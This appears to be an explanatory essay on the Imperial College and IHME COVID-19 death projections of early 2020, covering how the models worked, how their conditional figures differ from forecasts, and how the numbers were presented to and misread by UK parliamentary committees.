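# Epidemic model projections presented to legislators in early 2020, and their lessons for AI scenario forecasts

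## Projections, forecasts and scenarios in early 2020

In early 2020, with no vaccine against COVID-19, governments used epidemic models to judge how many people the disease might kill and what they could do about it. A team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, produced one prominent set of estimates of deaths, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle produced another. Both sets reached politicians within weeks and drew criticism almost at once.

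Some of that criticism began with two British numbers that look incompatible. On 16 March, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) put deaths in Great Britain at about 510,000. Nine days later, Ferguson told MPs that deaths were "unlikely to exceed about 20,000" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2020). The Washington Times (2020) called this a "startling turnaround".

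Yet Ferguson attributed the lower figure to the same report, and the report supports this. It projects 510,000 deaths if there are no restrictions and nobody changes their behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. A later table assumes that the government isolates cases, quarantines their households, closes schools and universities, and has the whole population keep its distance. At the team's main estimate of how fast the virus spreads, the table projects between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years. The day after the hearing, Ferguson explained on Twitter that he had not lowered his estimate of how deadly the virus was, and that the two numbers assumed different responses to it. The Washington Examiner reported the thread in *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* (2020).

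### Conditional and unconditional figures

A scenario is a full set of conditions, or assumptions, that a modeller feeds into a model, covering policy, behaviour and some properties of the virus. A projection is the model's calculation of what would happen if those conditions held, for example if there were no restrictions and no change in behaviour. A forecast is what someone expects to happen, all things considered.

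In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, his evidence to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, Ferguson (2023) separates "What if" questions from "What will" questions. A "What if" question calls for a scenario, such as how many patients would need intensive care if ministers brought in new restrictions next month. A "What will" question calls for a forecast, such as how many cases there will be each day in a week's time, which can be scored against the case count a week later. A projection is harder to score because, if its condition never comes about, it describes a counterfactual that the actual number of deaths cannot directly confirm or refute.

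The difference is easy to write in symbols. Let D be some number of deaths and C a condition. A model run gives P(D | C), the probability of D given that C holds. A forecast is P(D), with no condition attached. Getting from one to the other takes a list of all the conditions that might come about, with no overlaps, and a probability for each:

P(D) = P(D | C₁) × P(C₁) + P(D | C₂) × P(C₂) + …

Averages also depend on guesses about politics and behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that Britain had only two possible futures: no response, with 510,000 deaths, or the full set of restrictions, with 20,000. Someone who gives "no response" a 1% chance should expect 0.01 × 510,000 + 0.99 × 20,000 = 24,900 deaths. At a 10% chance, the expected number is 69,000, and at 50% it is 265,000. The epidemiology is the same in all three calculations.

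Ferguson and colleagues called the no-response condition "unlikely" and gave no probability for any of the others. The figure of 510,000 was therefore not a forecast of British deaths, and nobody could turn it into one without adding the missing probabilities. Putting a number on "no restrictions" would also have required the modellers to predict whether ministers, who were among their readers, would impose restrictions.

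The documents of the time did not keep to this vocabulary. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that in an unmitigated epidemic "we would predict" 510,000 deaths, and IHME called its figures forecasts even though they were conditional. The label on a number is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a projection, a forecast or a scenario, and readers have to look for the conditions it depends on.

*Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of a report on the UK government's website with advice for future chief medical officers and chief scientific advisers, divides modelling of the future by how far ahead it looks and how much it has to assume:

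- Short-term projections extend the current trend in, say, hospital admissions by a few weeks, on the assumption that neither policy nor behaviour changes. They are least reliable when a wave is about to turn.
- Medium-term scenarios deal with a change of policy. Nobody knows beforehand how much a relaxed rule will add to transmission, so modellers choose several values, run each one forward from the date of the change and get a spread of possible curves. Later data show roughly which curve the country is on.
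- Longer scenarios run for several weeks or months and need assumptions about the virus, about future policy and about how people will behave. According to the chapter, people often mistake these for predictions, which they cannot be, given how many assumptions go into them.

All three are projections in the sense above, though the chapter uses "projection" on its own only for the short-term kind. *Report 9* belongs with the longer scenarios. IHME's first figure is harder to classify because it covered the next four months under a single condition and was called a forecast.

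### The quantities behind the figures

R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nothing is done to slow the spread. Ferguson and colleagues took 2.4 as their main value. The number falls as people become immune or cut their contacts, and modellers then call it R. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The higher R0 is, the more transmission a country has to block to stop the growth. In Ferguson's example, bringing R down to 1 means blocking half of all transmission if R0 is 2, and three quarters if it is 4.

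Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves R above 1, so the virus keeps spreading until enough people are immune. Suppression pushes R below 1 and keeps it there. In March 2020, that meant keeping it there until a vaccine arrived.

The infection fatality ratio (IFR) is the share of all infected people, including those with mild or no symptoms, who die of the infection. Projected deaths depend heavily on it. Ferguson's rough arithmetic for an unchecked epidemic gives about 500,000 UK deaths at an IFR of 0.9% to 1%, and 50,000 at 0.1%.

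*Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (IHME COVID-19 health service utilization forecasting team, 2020) gave a central estimate of 81,114 American deaths over four months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 38,242 to 162,106. The estimates assumed that every state without distancing measures would adopt them within a week and that all states would then keep them in place. The interval is wide, but it covers only the uncertainty about deaths if those assumptions hold. A reader who takes it for the full range of possible outcomes will be overconfident, because it leaves out the chance that states adopt the measures late or lift them early.

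### Why early death counts say little about restrictions

Deaths trail infections by about three weeks. Ferguson and colleagues assumed about five days from infection to symptoms and another five from symptoms to hospital. Patients who die often spend time in intensive care first, and Ferguson told the MPs that people typically reach intensive care two to three weeks after infection. Anthony Fauci, then the US government's leading infectious disease specialist, said at a briefing that new cases level off first, followed by hospital admissions, intensive care and then deaths (White House, 2020).

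Ferguson later told MPs that infections had been doubling every three to four days before the UK locked down, The London Economic reported. At that pace, infections double five to seven times in the roughly three weeks between infection and death. On the eve of lockdown, then, roughly 40 to 130 times as many people were catching the virus each day as on the day when those then dying had caught it. By that point, the government could no longer prevent most of the deaths of the following weeks.

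It also means that when Ferguson spoke to MPs on 25 March, two days after lockdown began, British deaths could not yet show whether lockdown was working. His estimate of 20,000 deaths depended on assumptions about how much restrictions would reduce contact between people. The American figures at the end of March had much the same limitation, and Fauci conceded that the effect of the first fifteen days of distancing was hard to quantify.

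### The people and bodies involved

Ferguson's team grew out of a research centre at Imperial that studies infectious diseases and had long worked with the World Health Organization. Five people wrote the team's first analysis of the outbreak in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and by mid-March about 80 staff and students were contributing. Ferguson said he had no meetings or discussions with ministers during the pandemic. His results reached the government mainly through two committees he sat on.

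SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, brings together outside scientists and the chief scientific advisers of government departments. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, co-chaired it. Ferguson told the MPs that SAGE assesses evidence, including the possible effects of interventions, but does not recommend policy. In its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, academic teams compare the results of separate models and try to agree a common position.

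SAGE also agreed the reasonable worst case, the UK government's planning scenario, which was meant to describe a severe but plausible outcome rather than the expected one. In practice, its assumptions were close to the best estimates. The *SAGE 2 minutes* (2020) give the first version an R0 of 2.5 and describe this as the middle of current estimates. At the end of February, SAGE accepted an IFR of 1% for planning, when the Imperial team's best estimate for Britain was about 0.9%. Ferguson suspects that the "worst case" label encouraged people in government to think that reality would probably be milder.

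IHME, an independent research organisation directed by Christopher Murray at the University of Washington's School of Medicine, had a narrower task. According to its *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), hospitals and state governments had asked when COVID-19 patients would outnumber the available beds and ventilators, and IHME produced its death figures while working on that question. It planned to update them routinely, whereas *Report 9* was a single comparison of policies.

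### January to June 2020

- 22 January: SAGE held its first meeting on the virus, as a precaution. The *Precautionary SAGE 1 minutes* (2020) record that the data were too uncertain for a reliable worst case.
- 28 January: SAGE made the existing pandemic influenza modelling group its formal subgroup, later known as SPI-M-O, and agreed the first reasonable worst case.
- 16 March: Imperial published *Report 9*. The White House issued fifteen days of distancing guidelines.
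- 23 March: the UK went into lockdown.
- 25 March: Ferguson gave the figure of 20,000 to the Commons committee.
- 26 March: IHME released its first estimates, with about 81,000 American deaths.
- 31 March: the White House presented a range of 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths even if people kept to the guidelines, as PBS's *Trump warns of 'rough' times ahead with new projected pandemic death toll* (2020) reported. At the briefing Deborah Birx, who coordinated the coronavirus task force, gave 1.5 to 2.2 million as the modellers' range without mitigation.
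- 2 June: Ferguson appeared before peers, in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *The science of Covid-19* (2020).
- 10 June: the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard Ferguson again, on the same day as Johan Giesecke, Sweden's former state epidemiologist.

### Four judgements

People who have looked back at these projections disagree about what, if anything, went wrong. Some hold that the projections were alarmist and frightened governments into restrictions that the evidence did not justify. Others think the lower figures, Imperial's 20,000 and IHME's 81,000, were far too low and gave false comfort. A third group thinks the projections were about right for the conditions their makers stated. A fourth blames politicians, reporters and the public for misreading numbers that were never predictions. The Ferret, a Scottish fact-checking outlet, took this view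 when it examined a widely shared graphic claiming that Ferguson had predicted 500,000 British deaths.

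## How the Imperial and IHME models produced their death figures

Imperial produced its figures by simulating millions of people infecting one another, while IHME fitted a curve to counts of deaths. Ferguson calls models like Imperial's "mechanistic" because they represent how a virus passes from person to person, and uses "statistical" for models that only describe patterns in data. A mechanistic model can compare policies that nobody has tried yet, whereas a fitted curve mostly extends what has already happened, in the same place or elsewhere.

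### Imperial's simulated country

Ferguson's team adapted its simulation, later named CovidSim, from code for pandemic influenza. The influenza studies had counted infections and cases but never deaths or hospital beds, so the team spent much of January to March 2020 adding those. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*, a scholarly account of pandemic projections, describes this as repurposing, in which modellers who lacked data on the new disease used substitutes or made assumptions from what they knew of other viruses.

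At the start of a run, the Imperial model divides a map of Great Britain into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people to match real population density. Census data determine their ages and household sizes. The model then assigns people to schools, universities and workplaces, using data on class sizes, staff numbers and commuting distances.

In the model, infection can happen at home, at school, at work or in the wider community, where it also depends on how far apart two people live. Ferguson and colleagues gave schools twice as many contacts per head as other places, because that reproduced the share of children who caught influenza in past pandemics. With these settings, about a third of transmission takes place in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community. This split limits what any single measure can achieve. Closing every school,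 for instance, directly affects only the school portion of the third that takes place in schools and workplaces.

The team also had to specify the course of an infection. In the model, symptoms appear an average of 5.1 days after infection. People who develop symptoms become infectious 12 hours before onset and are 50% more infectious than people without symptoms. Infectiousness also varies so much between individuals that a minority of simulated people causes most of the infections. The mean generation time, the average gap between a person's own infection and the infections they cause, is 6.5 days. Anyone who recovers is immune in the short term.

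The team based its main R0 value, 2.4, on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. According to Ferguson, an epidemic would double every five days at the low end of this range and every 3.8 days at the high end.

Finally, the team set the simulation's starting point by working backwards from deaths, because British testing was too patchy to show how many people had the virus. It introduced infections at a rate that doubled every five days from early January, and adjusted that rate until the simulation matched the number of deaths recorded by 14 March, which was 20 for Great Britain. If the official count had missed some deaths, the real epidemic was further along than the simulated one. Ferguson says this happened, and that it made the projected dates wrong but didn't change the projected totals for an epidemic with no response.

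### From infections to deaths

To estimate deaths from infections, the Imperial team needed the infection fatality rate (IFR), the share of infected people who die. Dividing deaths in Wuhan by recorded cases would have greatly overstated this rate, because most infections there were never recorded.

Ferguson and his team used tests from repatriation flights to estimate how many infections the official count missed. Between 29 January and 8 February, twelve flights took foreign citizens home from Wuhan, and every passenger was tested, with or without symptoms. From the share who tested positive, the team estimated that about 1% of Wuhan's population was infected at the late-January peak. Assuming an infected person tests positive for 14 days, the official count included only about one infection in 19, with a range from one in 10 to one in 35. The team used that ratio to scale down the death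 rate among recorded cases. In early March, with further data, it estimated an infection fatality ratio (IFR) of 0.7% for China. Adjusting for Britain's older population raised the estimate to 0.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 1.4%. Later antibody surveys broadly supported the figure.

The average IFR used by Ferguson and colleagues combined rates that rose steeply with age: 0.002% for children under ten, 0.15% for people in their forties, 2.2% for people in their sixties and 9.3% for people aged 80 or over.

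In the simulation, 4.4% of infected people go to hospital, 30% of those need critical care, and half of the critical-care patients die, so deaths in critical care equal 0.66% of infections. The team then set the death rate among other hospital patients so that total deaths matched the infection fatality rate (IFR) they had chosen as an input, 0.9%. Shortly before publication, reports from Italy and talks with the National Health Service led them to double the share of hospital patients needing critical care from 15% to 30%. This raised the number of critical-care beds needed but didn't change the number of deaths, because the IFR was already fixed.

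### Checking the 510,000 by hand

A short calculation gets close to the best-known Imperial figure without any simulated households or schools. Let z be the share of the population that has caught the virus by the end of an epidemic with no restrictions and no change in behaviour. Each infected person has enough contact with others to pass the virus to R0 people if nobody is immune. If these contacts fall at random, the average person receives R0 × z of them over the whole epidemic, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−R0 × z). People who receive none are the ones who escape infection, and they make up 1 − z of the population. With R0 at 2.4, this gives:

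z = 1 − e^(−2.4z)

No simple rearrangement solves this, but repeated guessing does. Putting 0.80 into the right-hand side gives 0.85, putting that back in gives 0.87, and the values settle at about 0.88. Roughly 88% of people catch the virus. Great Britain had about 65 million inhabitants, so:

65 million × 0.88 × 0.009 ≈ 515,000 deaths

The match with 510,000 owes a little to luck. In the simulation, 81% of people catch the virus, and using that share in the same calculation gives about 474,000 deaths. The simulated share is lower than the formula's because the formula assumes everyone mixes at random, while people in the simulation keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, many of whom have already had the virus. Reaching 510,000 deaths with 81% infected requires an average IFR of about 0.97%, slightly above the rounded 0.9%. This difference is small compared with the team's own interval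 for the IFR.

So the figure of 510,000 depends very little on the details of CovidSim. Ferguson says that every model in use in SPI-M-O would have projected at least 80% of people being infected at an R0 of 2.5 or more. His team later switched to a simpler model and to final-size calculations like the one above, and got almost identical results for the UK. The quality of the code, which critics later attacked, could therefore have had only a limited effect on this number.

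The IFR matters far more. Projected deaths are proportional to it, which Ferguson acknowledges the report could have said outright. Applying the team's interval of 0.4% to 1.4% to the 510,000 gives roughly 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. *Report 9* printed the IFR interval in a table heading but gave the death toll as a single number. Changing R0 has a milder effect on the no-response total, which is 410,000 at an R0 of 2.0 and 550,000 at 2.6.

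The same procedure gave 2.2 million deaths for the United States, also with 81% of people infected. The American toll is lower per head because the population is younger.

Ferguson and colleagues called the no-response condition unlikely and wrote that it was "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour even without government instructions. The totals don't account for such changes or for extra deaths from overloaded hospitals, although in the same runs demand for critical care peaked at more than 30 times the supply in both countries.

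Of the two omitted effects, people staying at home out of fear would reduce deaths, and hospitals turning patients away would increase them. Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's at Imperial, included both in a model that SPI-M-O considered on 11 March. He assumed that the IFR would rise four- or fivefold once hospitals were overwhelmed, and that frightened people would slow the epidemic so that it lasted up to 18 months. He estimated 400,000 to 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson agreed that the IFR could plausibly rise if hospitals were overwhelmed, but thought the extra assumptions were hard to defend in detail. He saw no support in the historical record for the idea that changes in behaviour would prolong the epidemic by a year or more. He left both effects out of *Report 9*. He defends the no-response case on the grounds that modellers need a baseline to measure the benefit of acting, which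 is a good reason to calculate it but does not make it any more likely to happen.

### The five restrictions

The team compared policies by changing how many contacts simulated people had in each setting. Every measure reduced some contacts, and most also increased others, because people who stayed away from work or school spent more time with their families.

| Measure | Assumed effect on contacts | Assumed compliance |
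|---|---|---|
| Isolating cases at home for 7 days | Contacts outside the household fall by 75% | 70% |
| Quarantining the whole household for 14 days | Community contacts fall by 75%; household contacts double | 50% |
| Distancing by people over 70 | Workplace contacts fall by 50% and other outside contacts by 75%; household contacts rise by 25% | 75% |
| Distancing by the whole population | Workplace contacts fall by 25% and community contacts by 75%; household contacts rise by 25% | No separate figure |
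| Closing all schools and most universities | Household contacts of students' families rise by 50%; community contacts rise by 25% | No separate figure |

These numbers were informed guesses. In a paper for SAGE three weeks earlier, the team had warned that, apart from school closure, it had no reliable estimates of what such policies do, even for influenza, so it had selected "plausible values". *Report 9* described its assumptions as largely pessimistic, but Ferguson considered it optimistic to assume that the over-70s could cut their contacts so sharply while everyone else carried on as normal, because many older people depend on carers. He kept the assumption to show that hospitals would be overwhelmed even if it held.

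None of the five measures is a lockdown, meaning a legal order to stay at home. Ferguson compares the strictest package with what the prime minister announced in the week of 16 March, before the lockdown of 23 March.

### Mitigation, and why more restrictions could mean more deaths

In the mitigation runs, restrictions lasted three months, except for distancing by the over-70s, which lasted four. The best combination Ferguson and colleagues tried was isolating cases, quarantining their households and having the over-70s keep their distance. It roughly halved deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States, assuming every patient could still get treatment. But demand for critical care would have peaked at eight times hospitals' capacity, even after they expanded it.

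A table in the report's appendix shows more deaths under some stricter measures, which looks like a mistake. With an R0 of 2.4 and an early start, the best combination of measures results in 258,000 deaths. Adding school and university closures raises the total to 363,000. If the whole population practices social distancing instead of only the over-70s, the total is 443,000.

The three-month limit explains this result. Strong restrictions prevent so many infections that most people are still susceptible when the measures end, and the virus then spreads among them. The weaker package lets younger people catch the virus while older people are kept apart from others, and by the time it ends the virus is running out of people to infect.

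Duration therefore matters as much as the list of measures. Isolation, household quarantine and distancing by everyone lead to between 415,000 and 443,000 deaths if they stop after three months. If the government instead keeps the first two in place and brings distancing back whenever the virus returns, there are between 85,000 and 98,000 deaths over two years. The totals differ more than fourfold, so anyone quoting one should also say how long the restrictions last.

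### Suppression and the "on" trigger

For the suppression totals, the team simulated two years. Case isolation and household quarantine begin in late March and stay in place. Population-wide distancing and school and university closures start whenever the weekly number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care passes a threshold, the "on" trigger, and stop when it falls to a quarter of that level.

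The table below gives Ferguson and colleagues' projected deaths in Great Britain with all four measures, followed by the totals for no response.

| "On" trigger (new intensive-care cases per week) | R0 = 2.0 | R0 = 2.2 | R0 = 2.4 | R0 = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5,600 | 6,900 | 8,700 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 8,300 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| 200 | 14,000 | 17,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 300 | 21,000 | 26,000 | 34,000 | 40,000 |
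| 400 | 26,000 | 31,000 | 39,000 | 48,000 |
| No response | 410,000 | 460,000 | 510,000 | 550,000 |

At an R0 of 2.4, waiting to act until there are 400 intensive-care cases a week instead of 60 raises projected deaths from 8,700 to 39,000. An unchecked epidemic that doubles every 3.8 to 5 days goes from 60 cases a week to 400 in less than two weeks. Ferguson says that Britain had already passed 400 a week, the top of the table's range, by 22 March, the day before lockdown.

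R0 also has a larger proportional effect on deaths under suppression than with no response. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths by about a third if there is no response, since most people catch the virus either way. With all four measures and a trigger of 200, the same change more than doubles deaths, from 14,000 to 30,000, because a policy that barely suppresses the virus is sensitive to small differences in how fast it spreads.

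The choice of package makes an even larger difference. With R0 at 2.4 and a trigger of 200, leaving out household quarantine raises the total from 24,000 to 30,000, and leaving out school and university closures raises it to 90,000. The second increase is probably too large, because the team assumed that children catch the virus as easily as adults do. Ferguson later concluded that this assumption had overstated the value of closing schools, especially primary schools.

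The same table in *Report 9* shows that the low totals require long periods of distancing. At an R0 of 2.4, distancing is in force for between 71% and 78% of the two years. In the runs where restrictions end for good after five months, infections rise again and a large epidemic follows later in the year.

The range of 5,600 to 48,000 deaths under suppression reflects only four values of R0 and five triggers. It is not a margin of error, because the IFR, the compliance rates and the effect of distancing were the same in every cell. Ferguson says that, given more time, the team would have tried other values for the restrictions, especially for distancing and household quarantine. A later study of CovidSim suggests that this would have widened the range considerably. Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) reported that three of the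 model's 940 inputs accounted for half of the variation in results: the latency period (the time before an infected person becomes infectious) and two that depend on what people do, namely the delay before an infected person isolates and how well social distancing works.

Other researchers have been able to run the code. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020) reports an independent rerun of the calculations, using data available in March 2020 and about 70 million simulated people. Rerunning a model can show whether its published outputs follow from its inputs, but not whether those inputs were accurate, such as the assumption that 70% of households would keep a sick relative at home.

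### IHME's bell curve

IHME's team fitted a curve to deaths, then worked backwards to the number of beds and ventilators needed, without modelling infections. Deaths seemed to the team a firmer basis for estimating hospital demand than the usual starting points, case counts and simulations of transmission. Case counts depended on how much testing each place did. The team thought simulations tended to overstate the need for beds because they left out how people and governments react. Imperial's model worked forwards, from infections to hospital admissions to deaths.

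*CurveFit Tool and Analyses* (2020), IHME's technical appendix, gives the formula for cumulative deaths per head of population:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and t is the time in days since deaths in a place passed 0.31 per million. Three numbers adjust the curve to each location. The level at which total deaths finally settle is p, the day on which daily deaths peak is β, and α controls how quickly the curve rises. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve:

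D′(t) = (pα/√π) × e^(−α²(t − β)²)

This curve is bell-shaped, and choosing it fixes several features of the forecast before any data come in. The curve is symmetrical, so a state that takes a month to reach its peak takes about another month to come down, as Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who works at the University of Washington but not for IHME, explained to Quartz. Exactly half of all deaths occur before the peak. After the peak, deaths fall by a larger percentage each week, whereas in an epidemic with R held steady just below 1, they fall by the same percentage each week and can continue for months.

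A letter in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, quoted in Covid Papers' *Some problems with the model US policymakers are using*, complained that IHME was relying on "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis". This description is fair, since nothing in the formula represents immunity, contact or contagion. Aravkin (2020), a member of the IHME team, defended the approach on the grounds that such curves are easy to interpret, pick out a signal from noisy data and keep long-range forecasts stable. The drawback of this stability is that the curve comes down on schedule even if the epidemic does not.

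### How Wuhan set the date of the American peak

Fitting a bell curve is easy once deaths have peaked. Before that, the total is hard to estimate, because a small epidemic about to peak and a large one still weeks from its peak can look the same in their early days. In late March, no American state was far enough into its epidemic to tell which kind it had. Wuhan was the only place in IHME's data that had been through a whole wave, so the team used it to estimate how soon deaths peak after restrictions begin.

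The IHME team first calculated how slowly each place had acted. *CurveFit Tool and Analyses* lists four measures: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home, and severely limiting travel. The team counted the days after a place passed the threshold of 0.31 deaths per million, giving less weight to days when some measures were already in force. In one version of the weighting, a day with one measure counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero.

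A state that spends six days with one measure and three days with two before adding a third has a delay of 6 × 0.67 + 3 × 0.334, or about five days. The team added the time that deaths kept growing in Wuhan after the city's restrictions, then rescaled the result so that Wuhan scored 1. Some versions of the model used this score to time the peak. They made β proportional to the score, with some allowance for differences between places, so a state with a higher score got a later peak. Other versions used the score to set p, the final level of deaths, and IHME combined the two kinds.

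The forecast for the next few days relied mostly on local data, while longer-range forecasts relied increasingly on the pattern from Wuhan. For states with too few deaths to fit a curve, the team used case counts to estimate when each would cross the threshold.

The team gave no weight to days with three measures in place, so it was in effect assuming that any three of the four would make an American state's epidemic follow the same course as Wuhan's. It acknowledged this, and also that all four might be necessary and that Americans might not comply as fully as people in Wuhan. These were large assumptions to base on one city, which had introduced all four measures within six days of crossing the threshold.

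IHME soon had more data. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which the same team posted in April 2020, drew on 13 places where deaths had peaked, including regions of Italy and Spain. The team had also begun to combine several overlapping bell curves, because many real peaks were turning out wider or more lopsided than a single curve allowed.

### The first American estimate

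The state projections added up to 81,114 deaths over four months. *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* projected that daily deaths would pass 2,300 in the second week of April and drop below ten between 31 May and 6 June.

Those dates nearly determine the total. As a rough check, if the whole country followed a single bell curve, with a peak of 2,300 daily deaths on 12 April and ten on 3 June, daily deaths would fall by a factor of 230 in 52 days. Then α² × 52² would equal the natural logarithm of 230, about 5.44, so α would be about 0.045. The height of the peak is pα/√π, where p is the total number of deaths, so p would be about 91,000. IHME's total is close to this, but lower because its forecast was a sum of separate state curves. Most of the estimate follows from the height of the peak and how fast deaths fall afterwards, neither of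 which the country had yet observed in late March.

The team built the condition about restrictions into the delay score. If a state had not adopted all the measures, the team assumed it would adopt the rest within a week of the forecast. The formula did not account for lifting them. From 17 April the team allowed three weeks instead of one and began to use mobile phone data on people's movements.

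The team calculated the interval of 38,242 to 162,106 from how precisely the data determined the curve's three parameters and how much those parameters varied between places. The calculation assumed a bell-shaped curve, so it did not allow for an epidemic with a long, slow decline. According to Aravkin, for forecasts from 5 April the team replaced this method with one based on the size of the errors in the model's earlier predictions.

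### Many futures or one

The Imperial team could simulate lifting a restriction in September because CovidSim tracks who is still susceptible. In the simulation, infections then rose again. IHME's curve could not be used this way because it does not represent susceptible people and cannot rise again after its peak. It could only be used to compare the timing of restrictions, since a later date produces a higher delay score. Aravkin noted that the curve's assumed shape required distancing to stay in place.

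CovidSim's flexibility depended on many inputs, some of them guesses about how people would respond to restrictions that no country had kept up for so long. IHME's model was less flexible, but it needed far fewer assumptions, and IHME could check its curve against new deaths every day. That trade-off was reasonable for a hospital manager who wanted to know how many ventilators to find by mid-April, but less so for anyone deciding when to reopen a state.

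Imperial and IHME calculated American deaths under different conditions. Imperial's figures covered a whole epidemic, with 2.2 million deaths if there was no response and 1.1 to 1.2 million with mitigation. For suppression in the United States, Ferguson and colleagues charted the demand for intensive care but gave no death toll. IHME's figure of 81,114 deaths covered only four months and assumed that restrictions would stay in place throughout. Subtracting it from 2.2 million therefore gives neither the number of lives restrictions would save nor the size of any disagreement between the two teams.

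## How the Imperial figures were put to the UK Parliament

On 17 March 2020, the day after Imperial published *Report 9*, the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee questioned Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, about how ready the NHS was for the epidemic (transcript in *Coronavirus*, 2020). Jeremy Hunt, the committee's chair and a former health secretary, began by asking whether the government had switched from mitigation to suppression over the weekend. Vallance called the difference "semantic" and said the aim was always to hold infections at a level that hospitals could cope with.

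In *Report 9*, Ferguson and colleagues projected about 250,000 deaths under the best mitigation policy and at most 48,000 with all four suppression measures, a difference of more than 200,000. An MP who accepted Vallance's answer could easily have missed this difference. In *Covid-19*, a BMJ news story published that day, Mahase (2020) attributed the government's change of plan to the 260,000 deaths that modelling showed under the old plan.

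### The hope of 20,000 deaths

A few questions later, Hunt said that if the measures announced the previous day worked as hoped, the death toll might be under 20,000 instead of several hundred thousand. Vallance agreed that this was the hope. He said 20,000 or fewer deaths would be "a good outcome", though "still horrible", and compared that total with the roughly 8,000 excess deaths in a normal flu season.

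Hunt brought up the 20,000 figure, the condition attached to it, and the higher figure for comparison. Vallance endorsed 20,000 as a figure to aim for. Nobody asked him how likely it was, and he did not say.

The death toll MPs heard on 17 March was also paired with weaker measures than those that produced it in *Report 9*. The day before, the government had asked people with symptoms to isolate, their households to quarantine and everyone to keep their distance, most strictly the over-70s. Schools were still open, and Vallance told the committee that closing them was "a bit lower down the list" of effective measures. For isolation, household quarantine and distancing by everyone, with schools open, Ferguson and colleagues had projected 85,000 to 98,000 deaths at their main R0, more than four times the total Hunt and Vallance were discussing. Ministers closed schools later that week, though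 Ferguson came to think that the model had exaggerated the benefit of doing so.

Vallance was more careful about the effects of single measures. He said that isolating cases might lower the peak by about 20%, household quarantine by 25% and general distancing by about 50%, and that these effects would not simply add up. He warned that this was "just modelling". When Luke Evans, an MP and a doctor, asked about confidence intervals, Vallance said they were very wide and gave 15% to 25% for case isolation as an example. He did not give a range for total deaths.

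Nearly thirty questions after the exchange about 20,000 deaths, Laura Trott asked whether the measures might last 18 months. Vallance expected them to last months but didn't know how many, and he thought the virus would probably come back when they ended. A second wave would add to any death total, but nobody returned to the 20,000 figure.

### Intensive care, strategy by strategy

Ferguson gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 March, two days into lockdown. He appeared by video because he was recovering from the virus. Greg Clark, the chair, asked why the estimates of intensive-care demand that ruled out mitigation had arrived only in mid-March. Ferguson said that the expected demand had doubled, and that under mitigation even two or three times the normal number of beds would have been too few.

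Clark recalled from the report that demand would peak at 30 times capacity. Ferguson replied that this was for an unmitigated epidemic. He said that with mitigation the peak would be about eight times capacity, or about three times now that the NHS had found more beds. Clark then took "threefold" to describe the measures the prime minister had announced that week. Ferguson replied that it applied to the mitigation strategy, which the government had abandoned. Under the current strategy, some areas would come very close to capacity, but he was "reasonably confident" that the country as a whole would stay within it.

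Clark had read the paper and was paying attention, but he attached a number to the wrong policy twice in a few minutes. This did no harm because he said aloud what he had understood, so Ferguson could correct him.

The table below brings together what MPs heard about each strategy over the whole of Ferguson's evidence.

| Strategy | Peak demand for intensive care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 30 times capacity | Not mentioned |
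| Mitigation | About 8 times capacity, or 3 times with the new beds | Over 200,000 |
| The current strategy (suppression) | Within national capacity, with some areas very stretched | Unlikely to exceed about 20,000 |

While Ferguson was giving evidence, neither he nor any MP mentioned 510,000 deaths, or any other total for an epidemic with no response. Journalists added that number afterwards.

### The answer on deaths

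Clark then asked when the epidemic would peak, how many people it would affect over the next six months or so, and how many would die. Each question called for a single number, and Clark did not specify a policy in any of them.

In his first answer, Ferguson restated and stressed the condition that the measures had to work as expected. If they did, he said, demand for intensive care would peak in two and a half to three weeks. He found the second question very hard to answer precisely, but thought that up to 5% of Londoners, or at most 10%, might catch the virus.

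He said the team had assessed in its 16 March report that, if the country in effect locked down and people kept strictly apart, deaths would probably be "unlikely to exceed about 20,000". The total could also be substantially lower, he said. He also warned that this was not a detailed projection from the most current data and that real-time modelling would have to refine it.

The answer was short, but it gave the number's source, its main condition and a caveat. Ferguson left several other conditions unstated:

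- **The period.** Clark had just asked about six months, whereas the suppression totals in *Report 9* cover two years.
- **How long restrictions last.** At the main R0, distancing was in force for at least 71% of those two years.
- **When restrictions start.** With all four measures at that R0, only the runs that began distancing at 100 or fewer new intensive-care cases a week stayed below 20,000 deaths. Britain had already passed that level, as Ferguson later worked out.
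- **The properties of the virus and people's compliance.** He didn't mention the R0, the infection fatality ratio or the assumed fall in contacts.

A witness can't include all of that in one answer. But this time Clark handed over to another MP, Aaron Bell, without asking a follow-up question that could have brought some of it out.

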